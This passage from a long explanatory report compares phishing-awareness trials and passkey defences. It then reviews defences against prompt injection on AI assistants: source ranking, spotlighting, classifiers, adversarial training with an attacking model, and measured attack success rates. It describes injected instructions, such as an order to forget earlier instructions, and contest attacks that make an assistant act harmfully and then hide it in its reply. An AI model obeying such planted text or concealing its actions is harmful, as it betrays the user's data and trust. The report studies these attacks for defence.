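Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should also have been more likely to finish the pages of tips, yet those who finished them did no better afterwards. This is some evidence that the exercises taught people something, but it isn't conclusive. To complete a page of tips, an employee only had to press a button at the bottom, whereas the exercises required an answer to every question. The people who finished an exercise may therefore have been more careful than those who pressed the button.

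### When training makes people click more

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported a worse result. Over a 15-month trial, 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half were randomly assigned to see a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering their password. The other half, the control group, saw no training page.

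The group with training clicked 3,593 times, and the control group 3,087 times. The gap in dangerous actions was wider, at 2,730 to 2,155. The training page followed the industry's usual practice, but reading it was voluntary, so the trial does not show what compulsory lessons would have done.

Answers to a questionnaire suggest a possible explanation. Among the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and not all of them had seen the page.

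This trial also casts doubt on Tóth and colleagues' conclusion that immediate feedback was the reason about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, even though half of all participants were in the control group. The two sets of emails were different, but evidently most people who make one such mistake do not repeat it within a year or so, with or without a lesson.

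The same company tested a warning, shown at the top of the simulated emails, that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times. The short warning therefore cut clicks by almost two thirds, far more than any of the workplace lessons did. But the company put these warnings only on the simulated emails. Staff might have paid less attention if the warnings had also appeared on legitimate messages, since people get used to alerts that are often wrong.

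### A lesson or a reminder

Some of the same researchers later tried to find out which part of embedded training has an effect. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues ran a trial in which 4,554 employees received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. The control group received no training and was not told about its mistakes.

This time the training did no harm. It did not significantly change how often people clicked again, but it reduced how often they went on to enter their login details. Among those who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of the group that had only the usual training. The difference is statistically significant, but the percentages represent about ten people in the control group and one in the training group.

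In another group, employees got a warning instead of a lesson after their first mistake. The company emailed them the next morning, copying their manager, to say that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. This group protected its login details about as well as the trained group and clicked on fewer links.

Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works mainly as a reminder that phishing exists, and that its content adds little. In interviews, even employees who had failed at least two of the three tests did not feel the training had told them anything new. They had known about phishing but had not been thinking about it at the time. The researchers also offered a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email, which did not help.

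If the benefit comes from a reminder, it may not last long. All three emails arrived within six weeks, so this trial could not show how people would behave several months later.

### What the lesson page says

The content of training may matter more than that trial suggests. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192,840 observations from 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university between 2016 and 2020. Each observation recorded how one employee responded to one email. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson page, so the study had no untrained control group.

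People who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for people who did not. Most of that difference arises because some employees click on links more than others. The researchers used two statistical methods to account for this, and estimated that a click followed by a lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Since the click and the lesson always came together, the study can't separate their effects.

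The increase also depended on whether the next email used the same persuasive tactics as the last one, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. It was about 4 points when the emails shared no tactics and about 11 points when they used exactly the same ones.

Hydari and colleagues then compared different lesson page designs. When the page had none of the features they were studying, a click raised the chance of another by 6.2 points. When the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited, the increase was only 1.3 points. When it also urged people to report suspicious emails, the increase almost disappeared. Marking the warning signs on a copy of the email made repeat clicks slightly more likely.

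People who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson page were more likely to click again than people who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues suspect that people learn from a friendly page that clicking has no consequences. This resembles the false sense of security that Lain and colleagues found in their questionnaire.

These results offer useful suggestions for designing a page, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because each of the university's campaigns had its own email and its own page. The pages about emotions and mental shortcuts appeared only with emails that appealed to curiosity, so part of the apparent effect of a better page may have come from the email.

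### When one click is enough

Even effective training may not protect an organisation if the attacker needs only one person to click. Suppose an email reaches *n* people and each has a probability *p* of clicking. If their decisions are independent, the probability that nobody clicks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In the hospital trial, a median of 10% of employees clicked in each simulation, and training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The table compares click rates of 10% and 8.3%. The last column uses 1.8%, the click rate for the least successful email in that trial.

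| People who receive the email | Chance of at least one click if *p* = 10% | If *p* = 8.3% | If *p* = 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 17% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 60% |

When an attacker targets 50 people, the training makes almost no difference to whether at least one of them clicks. The click rate would have to fall to about 1.4% to reduce the attacker's chance of success to one half.

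Real decisions are not independent, so the chance that somebody clicks can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Some people are much more likely to click than others, and for a given average click rate, such differences raise the chance that somebody will click. On the other hand, colleagues may warn each other, or the whole office may receive an unconvincing email. Shared influences like these raise the chance that nobody clicks.

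The calculation also assumes that one click gives the attacker everything they want. This is often reasonable for a company, where one stolen password can provide a way into the network. It is less reasonable when an attack on an AI assistant takes only the data of the person who clicked. The number of victims then matters, and training would help by reducing the expected number among 50 people from five to about four. An assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot falls in between, because one employee's account may give access to many shared files.

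### The value of one report

The same arithmetic can also help defenders, because a company needs only one person to report an email to learn about an attack. In the 15-month trial, the company gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious messages, and participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or about 9%. If 50 people receive an email and each independently has that chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is over 99%.

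About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and between 30% and 40% within half an hour. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. Only 68% of their reports were accurate, but software sorted the reports first and left the company's IT department with about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

The button also helped find real attacks. In the last five months, employees reported genuine phishing emails 918 times. By looking for similar messages, the researchers linked these reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails to the company.

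This is the best evidence in these trials that ordinary employees can help to stop attacks, but it does not show that lessons made them helpful. The company had made reporting easy and advertised the button in its internal news. People who received a message confirming that they had caught a malicious email went on to report more, so feedback seems worth providing. Office workers who used computers every day reported 22% of their simulated emails, while people who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop staff, reported less than 8%.

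Reporting would be less effective against many attacks on AI assistants. An assistant can send out a password within moments of the click, so a report five minutes later can protect only people who have not yet clicked. People also have to see an attack to report it, so they would rarely report hidden text or emails they haven't opened. Reports are more likely to help with "Summarize with AI" buttons and false warnings like those in ChatGPhish, which people can see. A single report of one of these to the assistant's maker could lead to a change that protects all its users.

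### No trials with AI assistants

All of these studies tested people on phishing. A search found no trials that taught people to recognise prompt injection, malicious links to assistants or planted memories. The closest was *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), a pilot study with 51 students. Two groups of 18 each spent 30 minutes on a different training program, and a third group of 15 had no training. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz about phishing emails. The quiz measured what students knew straight after the training, but the larger trials found that people often know about phishing and click anyway.

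Training may work better or worse for AI assistants than it did for phishing. Phishing lessons mostly told employees what they already knew, but many people have probably never heard that a link can contain instructions for their assistant, or that a web page can change its memory, so they have more to learn. They can also check what their assistant has stored in memory when they are not busy, whereas a phishing email often arrives in the middle of other work.

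On the other hand, people would find it harder to learn from their mistakes, because an assistant that has just leaked an email may still give a good answer.

The maker of an assistant could test some of this without putting anyone's data at risk. It could add a harmless false entry to the assistant's memory for each volunteer in a security study, remind a randomly chosen half to check their settings, and count how many in each half found and deleted the entry.

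## The case that phishing has to be solved in the technology

Critics of user education have argued since the 1990s, before the large phishing trials, that engineers should not build security systems that depend on users being careful. Most of their reasons would still apply even if training had worked much better than it did at UC San Diego Health.

### Careless users or careless rules

The argument began with passwords. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month. Others satisfied the rule with a series such as name1, name2 and name3, but they mixed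 up the versions and wrote those down too.

A rule intended to make passwords safer had the opposite effect because it required people to remember more than they could. Adams and Sasse concluded that security departments were blaming staff for behaviour that their own systems had caused. They wanted companies to explain the threats to staff as well as redesign the rules. One employee, for example, thought a wife's maiden name would make a safe password, and nobody had told him otherwise.

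Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, went further in a column of 25 October 2004, which Financial Cryptography's *Encrypt everything* (2004) quoted three days later. He thought education should not be the main defence. He argued that attackers change their methods faster than ordinary people can learn them, and that the technology's makers should carry the burden. He also worried that education could frighten people, some of whom were already refusing to give their email addresses to honest shops.

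Nielsen disagreed with people who compared online caution to locking a car, because a car lock only has to stop nearby thieves, whereas one attacker who finds a security hole can reach billions of computers.

Nielsen's remedies were less convincing. He wanted computers to encrypt and digitally sign all information, turn on every security setting by default and update themselves. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Small Bits on Usability* (2005) replied that encrypting and signing data does not stop a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets an attacker's input overwrite a program's memory. And if the strictest settings get in the way of work, people learn to turn them off. Nielsen also wanted a simple sign telling users whether information came from a trusted source, but that defence still fails when nobody looks at the sign.

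Stefan Görling, a doctoral student in Stockholm, thought people would often fail to look. He told a security conference in 2006 that security will always be a secondary goal for users (Evers, 2006, *Security expert*). A person who opens an invoice is trying to get it paid. Even someone who has learned to spot phishing can't be on guard all day while doing something else.

In *The myth of user education*, Görling also asked whether specialists used the term "user education" to avoid admitting they had failed to build a safe environment. Employees leave bookkeeping to the accounting department, and he saw no reason to treat security differently.

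His audience was divided. Martin Overton of IBM said teaching users was like nailing jelly to a wall. But Jill Sitherwood, who worked for a large financial institution, had seen staff report more incidents after her awareness talks. Her experience fits later evidence that employees can help by reporting phishing even when many of them still click the links.

### The price of a minute's attention

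Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, suspected that people are often right to ignore security advice. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he weighed the time such advice takes from everyone against the harm it prevents for a few.

Suppose an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year and costs each victim an amount *H*. Advice that lowers the fraction by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* × *H* a year. If following the advice costs the average user more than that, it does more harm than good. Even perfect advice can't save more than *p* × *H*, the average user's yearly loss from the attack.

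Herley used a phishing victim rate of 0.37% a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage. The average loss is then 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses for one minute a day to avoid phishing takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average loss. Even advice that eliminated phishing would be worthwhile only if following it took less than 0.4 seconds a day.

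Herley valued the time of the roughly 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, so a minute a day from each of them was worth $15.9 billion a year. By comparison, he and a colleague had estimated annual phishing losses at $60 million, and banks appeared to refund most of that.

The minute gives users only partial protection, because attackers keep inventing new kinds of misleading address. Herley listed six, each of which needs its own lesson. A user who has learned to distrust addresses made of numbers must next learn to spot paypa1.com, where the numeral 1 replaces the last letter of "paypal", and then an address that begins with PayPal's real one and ends with the attacker's.

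These figures are rough, and some of Herley's assumptions favour his conclusion. His $60 million estimate was far below others at the time. He counted losses to consumers, but a company may lose much more when one employee gives up a password. He also measured the harm that remained while many people were already taking some care, so his estimate does not show what would happen if everybody stopped.

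Herley himself thought most security advice had some benefit, but he wanted less of it, ranked by importance. He liked embedded phishing training, which takes no time from people who do not click. The trials described earlier suggest that this training achieves little.

The same calculation shows roughly how effective advice about AI assistants would have to be. If users spend five seconds a day checking links that open their assistant, each loses about half an hour a year. If a victim loses ten hours to an attack, the habit saves time overall only if it protects at least one user in 20 every year. Nobody has published a victim rate for these attacks, but the known abuse is far below that level. Ten hours may understate the harm of a stolen mailbox, but even at a hundred hours, the advice would have to protect one user in 200 every year.

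### Who gets the blame

Advice can also affect who pays for an attack. Schneier on Security's *IT Security* (2009) pointed out that blaming the user can be profitable. British banks, for example, saved money by holding customers responsible for fraud on their chip-and-PIN cards. A bank that can do this has less reason to improve the cards than one that must refund the loss.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who later compared prompt injection with SQL injection, applied the argument to phishing at work in *Telling users to 'avoid clicking bad links' still isn't working*, a post from 2022 or earlier. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Phishing Defenses* quotes his premise that people often open links to sites they have never visited as part of their ordinary work, and that "being able to spot a phish is not their job". The NCSC reviews tests in which friendly teams attack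 an organisation's systems, and those teams commonly need to trick only one person. He also knew of people who forwarded suspicious emails from home to their work accounts, assuming their employer's defences would protect them.

Blame can also leave the security team less time to contain an attack, because an employee who expects trouble for clicking may keep quiet about it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that David C wanted security teams to thank people for admitting a mistake.

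The dispute resumed in 2025 with Take9, an American campaign that asked people to pause for nine seconds before clicking on a link, downloading a file or sharing something. Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath criticized it in *Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They noted that people click on links hundreds of times a day. At 200 clicks, the pauses would take half an hour.

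Schneier and Vishwanath's stronger objection is that waiting does not teach anyone what to look for. A pause can interrupt a habit, but someone who can't tell a real message from a fake one still can't after nine seconds. Even experts fall for phishing, as the activist Cory Doctorow and the security researcher Troy Hunt both recently had. Schneier and Vishwanath also objected to the implication that victims who had not paused were at fault.

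Yet they did not expect governments to regulate the internet, so they also described how to improve awareness campaigns. A campaign should first make people suspicious and then direct them to something specific, as an email program does when it warns that a message comes from a new sender. One reader replied that nearly all mail at their company came from outside, and that people no longer noticed the "external" label.

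### The argument and its missing premise

Taken together, these writers offer four premises:

1. People have to click on links and open messages from strangers to do their work.
2. An attacker often needs only one person to make a mistake.
3. Advice takes time from everybody, while attacks harm relatively few.
4. When an attack succeeds, the blame falls on people who cannot change the product.

On this view, the people who build and run the system should provide a defence that works even when an attacker fools the user.

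The second premise holds better in some settings than in others. Schneier on Security's *Security Awareness Training* contrasts computer security with HIV prevention, where the average person's behaviour matters because the disease spreads much less if half the population practises safe sex. On a company network, one lapse can expose everyone, though this matters less when an attack takes only the clicker's own data.

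The argument also has a gap. A defender of education can accept all four premises and reply that nothing better is available. WeLiveSecurity's *Multi-layering and user education* (2008) described that camp as believing that technology can't solve social problems. The conclusion therefore needs a fifth premise, that engineers can build a defence that works even when the user is fooled and that people will accept. Nielsen's list did not establish this, but engineers have since built such a defence against password theft.

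### How a passkey defeats a look-alike site

Marta, who banks at marlowbank.example, receives an email with a link to mar1owbank.example, which has the numeral 1 in place of the letter l. The page looks exactly like her bank's.

If Marta signs in with a password and a code from a text message, the attacker can get into her account. She types both into the fake page, and the attacker's server enters them on the real one before the code expires. The code proves that somebody has just received Marta's text message, but not that she typed it into the right site. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) describes all such methods, including codes from an app and requests to approve a sign-in on a phone, as "inherently phishable".

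Phishing-resistant authentication gives a fake site nothing it can reuse. The user can sign in with a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, or a passkey, which a phone, computer or password manager can store. Both can use WebAuthn, a web standard set out in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026).

When Marta registers, her device creates two linked numbers for marlowbank.example. It keeps the private key and sends the bank the public key. The private key can produce a digital signature, and the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Each later sign-in works as follows:

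1. The bank's server sends her browser a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before.
2. The bank's page asks the browser for a signature from the key that belongs to marlowbank.example. The browser checks that the page really comes from that domain.
3. The browser combines the challenge with the true address of the page and passes a digest of the two to Marta's device, along with the name of the domain.
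4. The device finds the key for that domain. Marta approves the sign-in, for example with her fingerprint, and the device signs.
5. The bank's server checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

In simplified notation, the device returns

*s* = Sign(*k*; *d*, *c*, *a*)

where *k* is the private key, *d* the domain, *c* the challenge and *a* the address the browser recorded. If anyone changes *d*, *c* or *a* afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

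Marta opens the fake page, convinced that it is her bank's. The attacker's server starts a sign-in at the real bank, receives a challenge and passes it to her browser. The fake page can request the key for marlowbank.example, but the browser blocks the request because the page comes from mar1owbank.example. The page can instead request a key for its own domain, but Marta's device has none.

Even if the attacker persuades the user to create a passkey for the fake site, the bank will reject the signature because it has never seen the matching public key. The signature also covers the fake site's address, so the attacker can't edit it. A signature captured during an earlier, genuine sign-in wouldn't work either, because it would contain an old challenge.

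Marta has made every mistake that phishing lessons warn about, and the attacker still can't sign in. She did not need to notice the numeral, because the browser compared the addresses exactly. The same comparison defeats the other tricks on Herley's list, such as an address that starts with the bank's name and ends with the attacker's. This protection depends on a trustworthy browser, and the bank must also run its own checks, as *Why Phishing Resistance Works* points out.

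### Google's experience

In early 2017, Google began requiring its employees to use physical security keys in place of passwords and one-time codes. KrebsOnSecurity's *Google* (2018) reported in July that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of the company's more than 85,000 employees since the requirement began.

Google's own wording was slightly more guarded. Engadget's *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero* (2018) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) called the result remarkable but noted that it did not rule out every kind of theft by phishing. The *Google Case Study* from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes the technology, omits that qualification and says there had been no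 successful phishing attacks.

Google had no control group, and its statement did not say how many accounts attackers had taken over when employees used one-time codes, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But zero takeovers among 85,000 people in about a year and a half is hard to attribute to careful clicking. Some of Google's employees must have clicked on real phishing links, just as more than half of the staff at UC San Diego Health clicked on simulated ones.

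The remedy took a long time to reach the public. WebAuthn became a web standard in March 2019, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026). The NCSC did not begin recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them until April 2026, more than 21 years after Nielsen's column. In its earlier *Passkeys*, the agency called them the future of authentication but described obstacles to widespread use. For most of those years, people had to decide whether to trust a page with their password, and advice was one of their few defences.

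### What a passkey leaves open

A passkey protects signing in. After that, the bank's server gives Marta's browser a cookie, a piece of data that keeps her signed in. WebAuthn doesn't change this step. If malicious software on her laptop copies the cookie, the attacker may be able to use her account without a password or a passkey.

Older ways of signing in are another weakness. If the bank still accepts a password and a texted code, the attacker can use the fake page to tell Marta that passkeys are unavailable today and ask for those instead. WebAuthn allows a site to register a new key for someone who has signed in with only a password, so a careless bank might then let the attacker register a passkey of their own. Google's rule was strong partly because the keys were compulsory. The NCSC says that large-scale attacks on passkeys are unlikely if services implement them correctly, but that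 is a broad condition.

Phishing can also deliver a malicious file, in which case the attacker may not need anyone to sign in. *Telling users to ‘avoid clicking bad links’ isn’t working* (Falcoz, 2022) summarises other technical measures that David C recommended against such files. For example, an organisation can allow only approved programs to run and make dangerous script files open in a text editor, which displays the code without running it.

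The hardest case is a payment that the victim makes willingly. Marta receives an email, apparently from her laundry supplier, with new bank details for the next invoice. She goes to her bank's real site, signs in with her passkey and sends the money to a thief. The passkey doesn't prevent this, because she is Marta and the site is her bank's. NCSC's *Phishing attacks* advises organisations to confirm important requests through a second channel, such as a phone call. That takes some education, but a company can also require a call before anyone changes a supplier's details, which protects it even if the clerk believes the email.

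The attacks on AI assistants resemble the false invoice more than the false bank page. In Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the link led to a genuine Microsoft site. A passkey would not have stopped these attacks, because the address was right and the account was the victim's own. The harm was in the text after the address, and a browser has no exact test for harmful text.

### Why the UK agency still trains people

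David C's post says that once an organisation has its technical defences in place, "it's still worth training users to spot suspicious links", because one of the defences may fail. Attackers may also approach employees through their personal accounts, which the employer's filters don't cover, and reports from staff help the security team learn what attackers are doing.

The NCSC's phishing guidance gives an example of these layers working together. A financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails carrying malware disguised as an urgent invoice. A filter stopped 1,750 of them. Of the 50 that reached inboxes, staff ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. Thirteen clicks did nothing because the devices had up-to-date software. The last one infected a computer, but the company detected and blocked the malware's attempt to contact its operator and cleaned the machine within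 hours.

Technology stopped most of this attack. The filter removed 97% of the emails, and the updates stopped 13 of the 14 remaining infections. But staff made 25 reports, some of them after clicking, and these were the company's first sign that anything had got past the filter. If all 50 recipients had clicked and the updates had worked equally well, the company would have had three or four infected computers.

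Shostack + Friends Blog praised David C's post but objected to one of his reasons for training, that defence in depth is "always good". It argued that every extra layer uses resources, and that people's time is the most precious resource an organisation has. Herley makes the same argument, and it applies to what employers teach as well as whether they teach. Checking every link takes effort all day, whereas reporting a suspicious message, or calling a supplier whose bank details have changed, takes a few minutes and is rarely needed.

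## Making the model itself resist injected instructions

Since software has no exact test for harmful text, AI developers have tried to train models that recognise planted instructions and ignore them.

The case for making the model itself resist injected instructions starts with how people use assistants. They want an assistant to read strangers' emails and web pages, so it has to judge what in them matters to the user. A good secretary uses the same judgement and doesn't send out the boss's bank statements just because a letter asks for them. Better judgement also helps where limits on an assistant's permissions can't, as when a web page tells it to recommend a fraudulent supplier.

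### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can teach a model that instructions from some sources outrank those from others. They train it on many conversations in which instructions from two sources conflict. For example, the user asks for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to forward an email. They reward the model for writing the summary without forwarding the email. In other conversations, the user asks the model to follow a harmless checklist in a document, so that it does not learn to refuse everything. After enough examples, the model should apply the ranking to pages it has never seen.

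The ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies who wrote each passage, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this largely by its style. Even a perfect ranking can't stop a pre-filled prompt link, because the link's text arrives as the user's own message.

### Marking untrusted text

Labels at the start and end of a long web page may be far from the injected instruction. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed marking the text throughout. They call this family of techniques spotlighting.

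In one version, the application replaces every space in the fetched text with an unusual character. Marta's fire-safety page might then begin "Every^kitchen^needs^a^fire^blanket". The developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model never to take orders from marked text. Because the mark appears between all the words, the whole text is labeled as fetched. In a stronger version, the application rewrites the page in Base64, a standard code that uses mostly letters and digits and that capable models can read.

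Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents, each containing a simple order to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. Telling GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, not to obey the document made almost no difference. Replacing the spaces in documents it summarised cut the attacks' success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. Encoding the documents in Base64 cut the rate to zero but made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks. The more capable GPT-4 handled Base64 well.

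These were easy attacks, not designed to get past the marks. Later work also questioned why spotlighting works. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind inserted a marker every eight characters in emails. They concluded that this helped mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, and they expected it to work poorly in some languages. If they are right, the marks work more by disrupting particular wordings than by showing the model which text to trust, and an attacker can look for other wordings.

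### Screening text before the model reads it

A classifier estimates how likely incoming text is to contain an injection, and the application blocks or removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. Google uses such classifiers as one layer of protection for its Gemini assistant (The Hacker News, 2025). A classifier learns only one task, and a developer can update it within days of a new attack without retraining the assistant.

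Injected instructions are hard to recognise because whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who wrote it. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is fine if the user typed it but theft if it came from a web page. EchoLeak exploited this ambiguity to get past Microsoft's classifier. OpenAI thinks such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

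Classifiers also flag harmless emails. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of ordinary emails. For every 10,000 emails, an application that blocks whatever the classifier flags will probably stop the one attack, but it will also block about 100 harmless emails. A developer can raise the threshold for flagging to block fewer harmless emails, but more attacks will then get through.

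### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including examples of all three methods. Most of the defences' creators had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested against fixed collections of old attacks or automated attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and refined them over many attempts. Their attacks succeeded against most of the defences in more than 90% of test cases.

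Against spotlighting, the success rate was as low as 1% for a standard set of attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the best failed 71% of the time. The study also included a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

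Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model, rather than prompt injections. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests they could see how suspicious the classifier found each attempt, which a criminal usually can't. Because they could keep revising an attack, a 95% success rate does not mean that a single malicious email has a 95% chance of working. The study does show that a low success rate for old attacks is a poor guide to how often new ones will succeed. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

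US government testers found a similar gap in 2025, when new attacks hijacked an AI agent in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the baseline attacks.

### Training against an automated attacker

Researchers had met this problem earlier with image-recognition models. According to Nasr and colleagues, training those models on a fixed set of attacks did little to protect them, but generating new attacks throughout training gave them real protection. OpenAI has since tried something similar on a large scale.

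OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name, built to attack other models. In each simulated task, GPT-Red controls one piece of text, such as the body of an email, and earns a reward when that text makes a defending model fail. The defenders earn a reward when they resist the attack and still complete the user's task. As they improve, old attacks stop working, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. It then used GPT-Red to produce attacks for training GPT-5.6.

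In a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red's attacks on the older GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers had succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the new model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports that Sol did not achieve this by refusing legitimate requests or losing other abilities.

The 0.05% figure covers only direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks. That rate is about 75 times as high, and it is the one that matters for someone like Marta.

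The order of training also favoured the defence. GPT-Red could adjust each attack to the replies it received, but OpenAI finished training it before training GPT-5.6 on its attacks. The test therefore shows how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained against. An attacker trained later to beat GPT-5.6 might do better.

### How well models resisted in 2026

The most detailed independent test is a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

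Participants could see the whole conversation that preceded the attack and revise their text after each failure, advantages that most real attackers lack. But in most scenarios they had to make the assistant both do the harmful thing and give a final reply that hid it, so a careful user reading that reply would have seen no sign of the attack.

Those models date from 2025. Gray Swan repeated the contest in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now publish some results for newer models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic publishes the most. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, released in July, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded.

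Zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also look for the cases in which the assistant is weakest rather than choosing at random.

Resistance also depends on the assistant's task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against the later Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

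Some of the improvement comes from safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone and 1.4% with the newest safeguards on.

Bao Yilong's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users, resisted 95.80%. Sol's failure rate was therefore 2.87%, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Luna's was 4.20%, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If OpenAI kept the same test, Sol improved and Luna got worse.

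Google publishes much less. VentureBeat, comparing the developers' safety documents, found no injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models, and a search found none for Gemini 4. Older results show improvement. SecurityWeek reported that an automated adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 attacks from their contest, unchanged, that had each beaten at least one model. Of these, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

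The table gathers the main results for models tested in 2026. The tests differ too much for anyone to rank the companies by them.

| Model | Attacks and attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
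| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by GPT-Red, which adapts; average per attempt | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, using GPT-Red's methods | 2.87% | Bao |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,679 stored attacks, no adaptation | 16% | Dziemian and colleagues |

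Within Anthropic's range, and for OpenAI's Sol, resistance has clearly risen. The developers are right about that.

### A hundred attempts

A low success rate protects a user only if attackers can't try often. The formula used earlier for phishing emails applies here too, with attempts in place of recipients. With a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. At 0.05%, Sol's rate for direct attacks, the result is about 5%. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% for indirect attacks, it is about 95%.

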